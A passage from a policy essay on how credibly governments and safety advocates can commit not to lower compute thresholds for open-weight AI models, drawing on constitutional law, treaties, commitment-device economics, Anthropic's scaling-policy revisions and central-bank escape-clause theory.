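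Vagle, writing in October 2026, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a judge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which could last 45 days without ordinary court review, would fit badly with these requirements.

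Suppose the courts did decide that publishing weights was speech. The government would almost certainly lose if it banned models for the political opinions in their answers. A compute threshold would have a better chance, because it applies regardless of a model's opinions. Judges might use the test Rozenshtein expects for people who publish weights as a protest, which requires an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and a restriction no greater than necessary. A threshold of 10^23 meant to prevent biological attacks would cover many models that couldn't help with one, so a judge might strike it down. That ruling would come close to enforcing the conditional promise, except that a judge would decide which models were dangerous.

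The government could still discourage open models in other ways, such as refusing to buy products built on them or restricting chip sales to the companies that train them. Mark and Scher think that even if the First Amendment applies, courts would probably let the government require developers to get approval before releasing a model. They expect the government to have more trouble keeping AI research secret, since it would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A developer might therefore be free to publish a paper explaining how to train a model but not to release the trained model itself.

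Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. If so, developers may get more protection from judges than from anything advocates promise. Federal judges serve for life, so an election doesn't replace them all at once. But courts can also reverse themselves, as the Supreme Court did in June 2026 when it ended the job protections that had rested on a 1935 decision.

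### Montana's right to compute

In 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law. The law lets state and local governments restrict people's private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. This is close to the strictest test courts apply under the First Amendment, and a developer can benefit from it without proving that weights are speech.

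The Montana law could be useful against a city or state agency that tried to restrict AI models. But it is an ordinary statute, so if a later Montana legislature required a licence to release models trained with more than 10^24 operations, judges would apply the later law. The existing law also concerns owning and using computing resources, and a court would have to decide whether that includes publishing weights for other people. Even if it does, preventing a biological attack is surely a compelling interest that could justify a restriction.

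Montana could make its right to compute harder to remove by putting it in the state constitution. Even that wouldn't restrain the federal government, because valid federal law overrides state constitutions. If the Commerce Department required a Montana developer to get an export licence before publishing its model's weights, the developer couldn't use the state right as a defence.

### Making the government pay

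A government can also promise to pay compensation if it changes the law. In the 1980s many American savings banks were failing, and federal regulators didn't have enough money to pay all the depositors. They persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing ones by letting them count the gap between a failed bank's debts and its assets towards the capital that regulators required, in some cases for as long as 40 years. In 1989 Congress largely ended this arrangement, which left institutions that had relied on it with too little capital. Regulators seized two of the three that later took their case to the Supreme Court.

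In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the government argued, among other things, that one Congress can't bind another. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. One of the three institutions in the case, Glendale Federal, won about $381 million. An appeals court upheld the award in 2004, 15 years after the law changed.

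Compensation could help a regulator distinguish a breach from a justified update. In the earlier example, restricting the ecosystem sacrifices later benefits of 4, so a regulator who can restrict it without paying compensation will break her promise if she expects a harm between 4 and 10. The government could instead have signed contracts that require it to pay developers 6 if it restricts.

| Expected harm | Gain from restricting | If restricting is free | If the government must pay 6 |
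|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | She leaves the models alone | She leaves the models alone |
| 6 | 2 | She restricts | She leaves the models alone |
| 12 | 8 | She restricts | She restricts and pays |

The payment deters her from breaking the promise for a small gain, but she can still act on strong new evidence. It also helps investors. In the earlier example, the company spent 40 on open-weight products and could expect only 33 back if the products took five terms to pay off. If the government had to refund the 40 whenever the threshold fell, the company could expect about 60.

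The threat of contract damages deters officials from breaking a promise only if they treat the payment as a cost. Damages usually come from the Treasury rather than the budget of the agency that broke the promise, and if a case takes 15 years, the officials responsible will probably be gone. Agencies also can't normally promise unlimited compensation unless Congress has authorised it. Contracts protect only the people who sign them. A start-up that had downloaded a model without signing anything would have to argue that a restriction on the model had taken its property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. Courts seldom accept this argument when an owner can still use the property in other ways.

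### Treaties

A treaty remains binding under international law when a new government takes office, but many treaties let countries leave. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was meant to last indefinitely, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States had left by June 2002. The Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but in practice presidents have ended treaties on their own. When members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979.

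Congress can also override a treaty within the United States by passing a later statute. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer living in California, visited China in 1887 with an official certificate that entitled him to return. Treaties with China also protected his right to come back. In October 1888, while he was sailing back, Congress cancelled all such certificates, and officials refused to let him land. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1889, while accepting that the new law contradicted the treaties.

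Countries can also agree in advance to let a majority make a treaty stricter later. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them. The original treaty required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. Within five years, for good scientific reasons, the members had agreed that developed countries should stop producing them by 1996. An AI safety treaty with a similar clause could let foreign governments help lower the threshold, even if an American majority wanted to keep it.

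A treaty would protect open-weight developers better if a breach hurt another country that could retaliate. A trade agreement, for example, could forbid its members to restrict models below a certain threshold and allow tariffs against any member that did. But trade agreements usually make an exception for national security, and a government that wanted to restrict open-weight models would probably cite that exception.

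## What besides law could make the promise hold?

A promise can also last because breaking it would achieve little, or because powerful people would fight anyone who tried. A commitment device is an arrangement, not necessarily a law, that prevents people from breaking a promise later or penalizes them if they do. Publishing a model's weights works as one, because no later government can collect all the copies.

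### What published weights protect

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by giving up an option. Soldiers who burn the bridge behind them can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire knows they will fight. When a developer publishes weights, it removes one of the government's options rather than one of its own.

The protection this gives users fades as the model ages. Suppose (with invented numbers) that users get 10 units of benefit a year as long as developers keep releasing better open-weight models, and that the benefit halves each year once releases stop, as closed models pull ahead. If regulators ban new releases after the first year, users get 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6 units over the next four years, a total of roughly 9 instead of 40.

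A hospital that uses a model to summarise records may lose less without new models than a company that sells coding tools, because the hospital's task stays much the same and it can keep fine-tuning the old weights. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, argues that products built on these models depend on the models continuing to improve. It predicts that a ban on Chinese models would destroy the emerging American businesses that run and fine-tune them.

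### What a later ban could reach

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Open Source For You, thinks it is "ultimately impossible" to ban Chinese open-weight models because anyone can get the weights online. MacCarthy disagrees, though he opposes a general ban and wants the government to outlaw only models that fail safety tests. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all these companies. He compares outlawing unsafe models to gun control, which many governments find worthwhile even though some criminals still get guns.

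Both can be right, because Chan is talking about copies and MacCarthy about convenient access. But law-abiding users need convenient access most. A hospital can't easily run a model that its cloud provider has removed and its lawyers have forbidden, while a criminal with a copy and a few rented foreign servers can. Nobody can recall the weights, but that protects the criminal's use of the model better than the hospital's.

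| Target | What a government could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Private copies | Forbid people to keep or use them | Most copies, because officials can't find them |
| Hosting sites and clouds | Order American companies to remove a model | Foreign hosts and direct sharing |
| Business use | Require disclosure, or forbid use | Renamed and modified models |
| Government suppliers | Refuse products built on a model | Companies with only private customers |
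| New releases | Require a licence before publication | Developers abroad |
| Training abroad | Restrict access to American chips | Developers who have enough other chips |

The law on published weights is unsettled. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence. That may overstate the effect, since the list mainly restricts what Americans supply to a foreign organisation. Export rules also make an exception for widely available software, and sanctions rules similarly exempt "informational materials", as Harvard Law Review notes. A later government might have to change these exemptions before it could stop downloads.

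It would also have to decide which models count. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, to a version that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. According to Zhou, the Senate's defence bill would set a broad rule for the Pentagon, covering models substantially derived from the listed ones by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

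Enforcing such a rule against private companies would be hard. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere about their use of Chinese models. The committees warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, and that replacing it later can take months. By November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026). A disclosure rule would not restrict use of the models, but it would give officials the list of users they now lack. This illustrates Volokh's point that one law can make the next one easier to enforce.

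A technology can be banned even when it is widely used. In 2012, Congress's intelligence overseers warned about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The carriers' dependence on the equipment seems to have delayed its removal by years and led the government to cover part of the cost, but they still had to give it up.

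Governments can also delay new models by limiting access to advanced computing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu (Z.AI) may postpone its November model launch to 2027, and that Moonshot's gap between releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, which could also cut off the supply abroad.

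### Who would fight a lower threshold?

Restrictions on new models would hurt companies that can lobby against them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik found that American reforms tend to last when they break up the institutions that supported the old policy and when companies invest heavily in the new policy.

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the board that had set fares and routes. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, new carriers entered the market, and soon few companies could have returned to the old system without heavy losses. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. It gave no organised group much reason to defend the simpler tax code, and Congress could still grant new breaks, which it soon did.

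An openness threshold could attract defenders, as the airline reform did. Open Source For You puts the price of Chinese AI services at about $0.18 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), against roughly $4 for comparable American frontier models. A company that processes 100 billion tokens a month would pay $18,000 for the Chinese services instead of $400,000 for the American ones. If a lower threshold removed the cheaper models, its monthly bill would rise by $382,000, which is enough to pay for lobbyists. Coinbase, Uber and Airbnb are among the companies that have adopted Chinese models to save money.

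Nvidia has even more at stake. Open models create demand for its chips from thousands of companies besides the few that train leading closed models. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October 2026.

But these companies will defend their own interests rather than the conditional promise. Nvidia might fight a threshold that stopped Reflection AI from publishing, but ignore one that only made a university file reports. Meta can afford compliance staff, so it might prefer a rule that burdens its smaller rivals. Patashnik's argument also applies to the groups that would support a lower threshold. Licensed verifiers would get more customers from it, and closed-model companies would face less competition.

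### Did the July coalition win?

The companies behind the July 2026 letter opposed early restrictions and asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, according to the text published by Microsoft. Eleven days later, the White House told leading AI companies that its new safety reviews would exclude American open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be tested. The government also refrained from sanctioning Moonshot.

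The timing suggests influence, and MacCarthy gives the campaign part of the credit for the exemption. But the administration had officially favoured open models for a year before the letter, so it might have exempted them anyway. The threatened sanctions concerned Chinese companies accused of copying, and officials could have had diplomatic reasons to wait, since talks with China on AI safety were due to begin in September. By October, Sacks also saw action as less urgent because defences against distillation had improved. Nobody outside the White House knows what officials would have done without the coalition, so we can't measure its influence.

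The coalition has had less success with its other requests. In November the chairs of the two House committees were still urging the administration to give open-weight developers more access to computing. That month's chip rule also threatened the supply of Chinese models that many American companies use. If the coalition has power, it seems better at stopping new restrictions on American models than at getting money or protecting foreign models.

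The exemption isn't secure. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so developers can't read the terms that protect them. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), open-weight models could still face review if their capabilities jump. An official could end the exemption without publishing a new rule or persuading Congress.

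The policy may also have depended heavily on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned over reports about his private life, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. President Trump and Vice President JD Vance had intervened because they were convinced that he alone protected American open-weight models, according to people cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026). Luther Lowe of the start-up investor Y Combinator told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that political trouble for Huang could be "a harbinger for a crackdown on open weights". Developers benefit while Huang has influence with the president, but the lasting reforms Patashnik describes had the support of many companies that would lose money from a reversal, and didn't depend on any particular executive keeping his job.

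### What an advocate can truthfully promise

A safety advocate can make promises about his own conduct, such as "I will publicly oppose lowering this threshold unless the following evidence appears." Developers want more assurance than that, but he can keep such a promise because it doesn't depend on what a regulator does.

Listeners would still need a reason to believe the advocate. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it doesn't limit what the speaker can do later. Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. The conditional promise is mostly cheap talk, because an advocate who secretly hoped to restrict all open models would also have good reason to make it.

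A costly signal is an act by which a sincere person loses less than an insincere one. Suppose a safety group publicly opposes a bill that would restrict harmless models. If it sincerely wants to leave those models free, it loses donations and friendships worth 2 units. If it secretly wants the restriction, it is also working against its own goal, and it loses 8 units in total. If being trusted by open-source developers is worth 5 units to either kind of group, only the sincere one will oppose the bill. Developers can therefore infer from the group's opposition that it is sincere, which they couldn't infer from a speech.

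A signal supports the promise only if it is evidence that the sender would keep it. Anthropic refused to sign the July letter and suffered for it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes it as the only frontier laboratory that declined, and as increasingly isolated among developers and policymakers. The refusal is some evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers of open weights seriously, though it may also reflect the fact that Anthropic sells closed models. It is little evidence that Anthropic would defend a harmless open model against a future regulator.

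A costly signal shows what a group wants today, but the group may want something else later. If it has put something valuable at risk as a hostage, it has a reason to keep its word even then. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

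Oliver Williamson applied this idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier may refuse to buy specialised equipment for one customer, because the customer could cancel the order and leave it with machines nobody else needs. The supplier can invest more safely if the customer also stands to lose something by cancelling. Williamson warned that whoever holds a valuable hostage may be tempted to keep it on a pretext, so a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the one the other king would less like to keep.

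A safety group could back its promise by depositing $1 million with an independent trustee and agreeing to lose it if an arbitrator found that the group had supported a lower threshold without the promised evidence. The forfeited money should go to a charity that neither side cares about. If it went to open-source developers, they would have a reason to accuse the group of a breach whenever the evidence was debatable.

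Publishing the evidence standard in advance costs less than a deposit and may matter more. A group could say that it will support lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP only if two independent laboratories find the same result. Each would have to find that a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, with its safeguards removed, substantially increased the share of novices who could complete specified steps towards making a pathogen. Developers could then compare the group's later lobbying with its own standard. They couldn't inspect classified evidence, but they could object if the group relied on it.

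The group would also have to say whether it will openly oppose an unjustified reduction or merely withhold support. Staying silent would be easier, but it would leave the developers to fight alone. Open opposition means testifying against a popular bill, perhaps a week after an attack. The pledge would be most useful to developers then, but the group would also be most tempted to drop it.

Advocates could also draft bills together with open-source groups. None of the three co-sponsors that supplied many of SB 1047's details was an organisation devoted to open-source software. If one had helped set the threshold, its members could later tell a committee what both sides had meant by it. A safety group that then supported a lower threshold would lose a partner it needed for its next bill, which would give it a reason to keep its promise. But the groups with enough staff to draft legislation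 may speak mainly for large companies, which could leave university laboratories unrepresented in the negotiations.

### How Anthropic's own pledge fared

AI companies have already tried publishing in advance what they will do when models become dangerous. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards if one of its own models reached a certain level of capability, for example in helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

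The policy is useful evidence because Anthropic controlled both the promise and the conduct it promised, with no election or court involved. The company also kept a public log of changes, where it admitted several lapses in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline and ran some others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The revised policy of October 2024 allowed six months between tests because the company thought rushing made them worse.

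In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting weights from theft, so that its safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and first put that level of safeguards into effect the same month.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the commitment to pause. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also replaced some firm commitments with public goals, and Anthropic said it would grade its own progress towards them. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

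Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the new version. Capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had become less interested in safety rules, and one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the most capable models.

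Anthropic learned of the ambiguity later, so changing the policy because of it looks like an update. Competition is a weaker excuse, because the company says it recognised from the start that it might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, and hoped governments would help by the time those standards mattered. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that if the commitment had always depended on what other companies did, the policy should have said so. That seems right, because readers could then have given the pledge less weight from the beginning.

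*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends judging each policy revision on its merits. Its writer says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had thought people would treat later changes as suspect. A pledge that nobody may revise can therefore discourage groups from promising much. But developers who invest relying on a pledge need to know beforehand which changes its makers consider acceptable.

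Anthropic did keep important parts of the policy. It built and deployed filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can now ask for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The company kept the commitments that it could define clearly and meet without too much burden, and gave up the one that might have made it fall behind its rivals.

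A safety group with a pledge about open weights would face the same ambiguity. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its levels, it added safeguards as a precaution. A safety group that was equally cautious about an openness threshold would support lowering it whenever the evidence was unclear, which might be most of the time. Its pledge would be much more useful to developers if it committed the group to leaving the threshold alone in those cases.

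In ordinary years, a charity might find its pledge easier to keep than Anthropic did, because it has no sales to lose by opposing an unnecessary restriction. A pause could have cost Anthropic billions in sales. But after an attack, the charity's donors and staff could push it to change sides, and developers would have no more power to stop it than outsiders had to stop Anthropic.

### Other people's pledges

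Even a group that keeps its pledge can't stop other safety groups from asking for a lower threshold. If there are ten groups, and each independently has an 80% chance of resisting that temptation after an attack, the chance that all ten resist is about 11%. A legislator who wants to lower the threshold can invite a group that agrees with him to testify, or someone can found a new group.

People in the same organisation don't always take the same side either. Four days after the first version of the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as Willison recounts. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, while OpenAI signed the letter against premature restrictions. The two positions are compatible,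 since someone can want to slow the frontier and leave smaller models unrestricted. But a pledge from OpenAI wouldn't bind Pachocki if he later argued for a lower threshold as a private citizen.

When one group changes its mind, other groups' promises can also become less credible. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments from AI labs worthless. Even a small charity that had never broken its word would have to overcome that suspicion.

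Several groups could sign the same pledge, with the same evidence standard and arbitrator. They couldn't silence the groups that stayed out, but developers could show a committee that the best-known safety organisations opposed a reduction. Legislators would then find it harder to present the reduction as what safety experts wanted.

Even a modest effect from safety groups' opposition could change an investment decision. The company in the earlier example would not spend 40 on open-weight products that took five terms of office to pay off, because it expected only 33 back. If the groups' opposition cut the chance of a reduction in each term from 20% to 15%, the company would expect 44 back, enough to justify spending 40. But the groups would have to keep opposing reductions for all five terms, and most of the people who signed the pledge would probably have left by then.

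## Should the threshold be bound at all?

An openness threshold that nobody could lower would reassure developers, but it would also protect any model below it that turned out to be dangerous. Economists studied a similar choice for central banks once they understood time inconsistency, and many settled on something between a rigid rule and complete freedom. For open-weight models, it is probably best to limit how officials may lower the threshold without fixing the number permanently.

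### A regulator who likes open models too much

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) suggests that a society can reduce inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes it more than the public does. People expect less inflation because they know she has little wish to surprise them with it. But when a large shock hits the economy, she lets employment swing more than the public would like. Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

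The counterpart here is a regulator who values open-weight models more than the public does. In the earlier example, with 6 in benefits received and 4 still to come, an ordinary regulator would restrict the open ecosystem at any expected harm above 4, although the original bargain was worth making for expected harm up to 10. A regulator who valued benefits at two and a half times their worth to the public would restrict it only above 10, without a law forcing her to. But if the ecosystem had brought 2 so far and had 8 to come, she would count the 8 as 20 and so accept a harm of 15, which is more than the 10 the whole ecosystem is worth to the public.

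Such a person would also be hard to keep in office, because a president who wanted stricter rules could dismiss her now that the Supreme Court has ended job protections for agency heads.

### An override that costs something

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a way to get a strict central banker's credibility without her rigidity. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) describes Lohmann's proposal, in which the banker is independent in normal times but the government can override her after a large shock if it accepts a penalty. The penalty discourages the government from intervening after small shocks. When a shock is large enough to make the threat of an override credible, the banker accommodates the government. If the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the size of the penalty, this arrangement works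 better than appointing an independent banker, whether strict or ordinary.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that models below an openness threshold will turn out to be dangerous and cause a loss of 100. Under a rigid rule nobody can act, so the expected loss is 10. A regulator with full discretion stops the danger, but developers fear what else she might do, which deters investment worth 15. With a costly override, she acts only when the danger is real. Each use costs 30 in disruption and compensation, or 3 on average, and the remaining mistrust deters investment worth 4, for a total expected loss of 7.

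| Arrangement | Expected loss if the chance of danger is 10% | Expected loss if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 10 | 20 |
| Full discretion | 15 | 15 |
| Costly override | 7 | 10 |

If the probability of danger is 20%, full discretion does better than the rigid rule, but the override is still best. With these losses, the override is best at any probability between about 6% and 37%. Below that range, even a little mistrust does more harm than the override prevents. Above it, officials would use the override so often that they might as well have full discretion.

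The ranking depends on officials using the override only against real dangers. At a 10% chance of danger, the rigid rule would do better if officials also used the override in more than one in nine of the harmless cases, even if developers trusted them as much as before. The ranking also depends on officials finding the danger before release. If they found it too late half the time, the override would lose 10.5 and full discretion 20, compared with 10 for the rigid rule. The power to lower a threshold is therefore much less useful if nobody tests models before release.

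### Mistrust can prove itself right

Britain and New Zealand let the government override the central bank in a crisis. The British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Mihov and Sibert point out that people are unlikely to agree on what counts as extreme, so a government might use the power in an ordinary slump.

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, found another problem with fixing an exchange rate but allowing devaluation in an emergency. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. Higher wages reduce employment, which gives the government more reason to devalue.

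Something similar could happen with open weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that overriding the threshold does an official 10 units of political damage, and that she also counts as a loss any value the open ecosystem would still have produced. If developers trust the threshold, they build an ecosystem worth 40, and she overrides only for an expected harm above 50. If they don't, they build one worth 10, and she overrides for any expected harm above 20. An expected harm of 30 then leads to a restriction only if developers had expected one. For this kind of reason, Obstfeld thinks an escape clause may leave a country much worse off than a permanently fixed exchange rate.

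Obstfeld also argues that the penalty must fall on the policymaker, not on society, and gives the example of a pay cut that goes back into the government's budget. Compensation from the Treasury wouldn't meet this condition. Congress could at least require the Commerce secretary to defend an override under oath within a month, which would take some of her time and perhaps hurt her reputation.

Mihov and Sibert would give the decision to a committee whose members serve overlapping terms and publish their votes, with no override. In their model, a new member who is tempted to cheat holds back when the stakes are small, because a reputation for strictness will be useful to her later, but gives in when a shock is large. The committee is therefore flexible mostly when flexibility matters, and nobody has to define an emergency. A committee on AI thresholds might behave this way too, but only if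 its members expected to keep their seats.

A simpler solution is to limit how far officials can go. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) consider a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public doesn't. They propose a cap on inflation, below which the bank may do as it likes. The stronger the bank's temptation to cheat, the tighter the cap should be. The equivalent for open weights would be a floor on the threshold. For example, the agency could choose any threshold above 10^25 FLOP, and only Congress could go lower. The FRONTIER Act's increase-only clause puts the floor at the starting threshold, so the agency would have no room to go lower in response to bad news.

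### The safety case against binding

Safety advocates have good reason to worry about any fixed compute threshold. Better algorithms may let developers build dangerous models below it, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

A recent experiment shows how late officials may learn of a danger. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, the open-weight model from Zhipu that the two House committees discussed. The model used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users to identify the flaws and build attacks that worked against six recent releases of the browser. The computing for the attack cost about $1,000. Merely loading a web page could have exposed the files on a user's computer and the passwords saved in their browser.

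When the researchers published this on 30 October, GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for more than two months, so an official who read it that day could have tried to restrict the next such model, but not this one. The finding doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 should have been above the threshold, since Mozilla could remove much of this particular danger by delivering its fixes sooner.

*Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. It recommends that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. A threshold that officials couldn't lower would let developers open any model below it without that evidence. In a separate article, Özcan and colleagues add that one major misuse could turn the public against openness altogether. If they are right, a rule too rigid to stop one dangerous model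 could hurt open-source developers more than a flexible one would.

The case for a rigid rule depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If the danger in the illustrative example causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the rigid rule has an expected loss of 100 when the chance of danger is 10%, while the expected losses under the other two arrangements stay the same. Someone who thinks a small open model could help start a pandemic will therefore reject a rigid rule even if it brings a lot of investment.

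Waiting also has an advantage, because Congress can still bind the threshold next year, when it will know more about what smaller models can do. But a company deciding this year whether to build on open weights can't wait for Congress, and Congress may keep postponing the decision indefinitely.

### The open-source case for binding

Ben Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, a developer of open models, puts the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. He wants officials to consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and how confident they are in their estimates. On this view, a 10% risk measured by several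 laboratories could justify a restriction even if a guess of 10% would not.

Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The Firefox experiment makes that claim hard to maintain about hacking. But the experiment is also the kind of specific evidence he asks for, so his standard still makes sense, though it might now allow restrictions it would have ruled out when he proposed it.

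He is more persuasive about the work that uncertainty creates. By his count, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. If it took one working day to find out whether a proposed lower threshold would affect each version, checking them all would take about 1,350 years of work, even if the regulator then dropped the proposal. Nobody would bother to check the many trivial versions, but the developers of serious ones would have to check theirs.

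Brooks also describes a "regulatory cliff" where an exemption for smaller models ends. Developers just above the threshold may be liable for what strangers do with their weights, without knowing how much care a court will expect of them. Lowering the threshold exposes more open developers to this risk.

Restrictions can also help foreign competitors. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice and innovation. Both papers concern measures that take products off the market. A duty to test a model before release would do much less damage.

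Brooks could accept such a duty. He says governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with public testing institutes and document why they decided to publish. He thinks this early notice would make an overbroad reaction less likely.

### Binding the procedure

Brooks and *Beyond the Binary* disagree about who must prove what, but both call for someone to review evidence before release. Congress could build on this by leaving the threshold open to change but binding the procedure for lowering it. The law could require evidence of a kind specified in advance, a public finding, a delay before the change takes effect, an expiry date, and a new vote in Congress to keep the lower threshold.

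This would have ruled out an order like the one in June 2026. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that officials published no technical finding, so outsiders couldn't tell whose account of the jailbreak was right.

All five requirements have drawbacks in an emergency. Gathering the stated evidence could take weeks, and a list of acceptable evidence written in 2027 may not cover a danger that appears in 2029. Testers might also have to start from scratch because, as MacCarthy notes, the government's current reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. Attackers could learn from a public finding which model to download and what to ask it. Officials could publish only their conclusion and show the details to a judge, but developers would then have to trust a judgement they couldn't check.

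Delay may be the requirement that does the most harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards. A delay of 180 days could use up all of that time. A law could therefore keep the long delay for products already in use and let officials hold back unpublished weights for 30 days while they prepare a finding. Holding back a safe model for a month does less harm than publishing a dangerous one, which would stay public permanently.

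Expiry can remove a restriction while the danger remains, and a developer could publish the model the next day. It also means that supporters of the restriction need agreement to keep it, where opponents would otherwise need agreement to repeal it. Suppose again that the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent, even chance of favouring the restriction. Without an expiry date, the restriction survives unless all three agree to repeal it, so its chance of surviving is seven in eight. If it expires unless all three agree to renew it, that chance falls to one in eight, whether the restriction was justified or adopted in a panic.

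Some laws with expiry dates have lapsed, while others have been made permanent. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, ended after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. But in 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance provisions that were due to expire.

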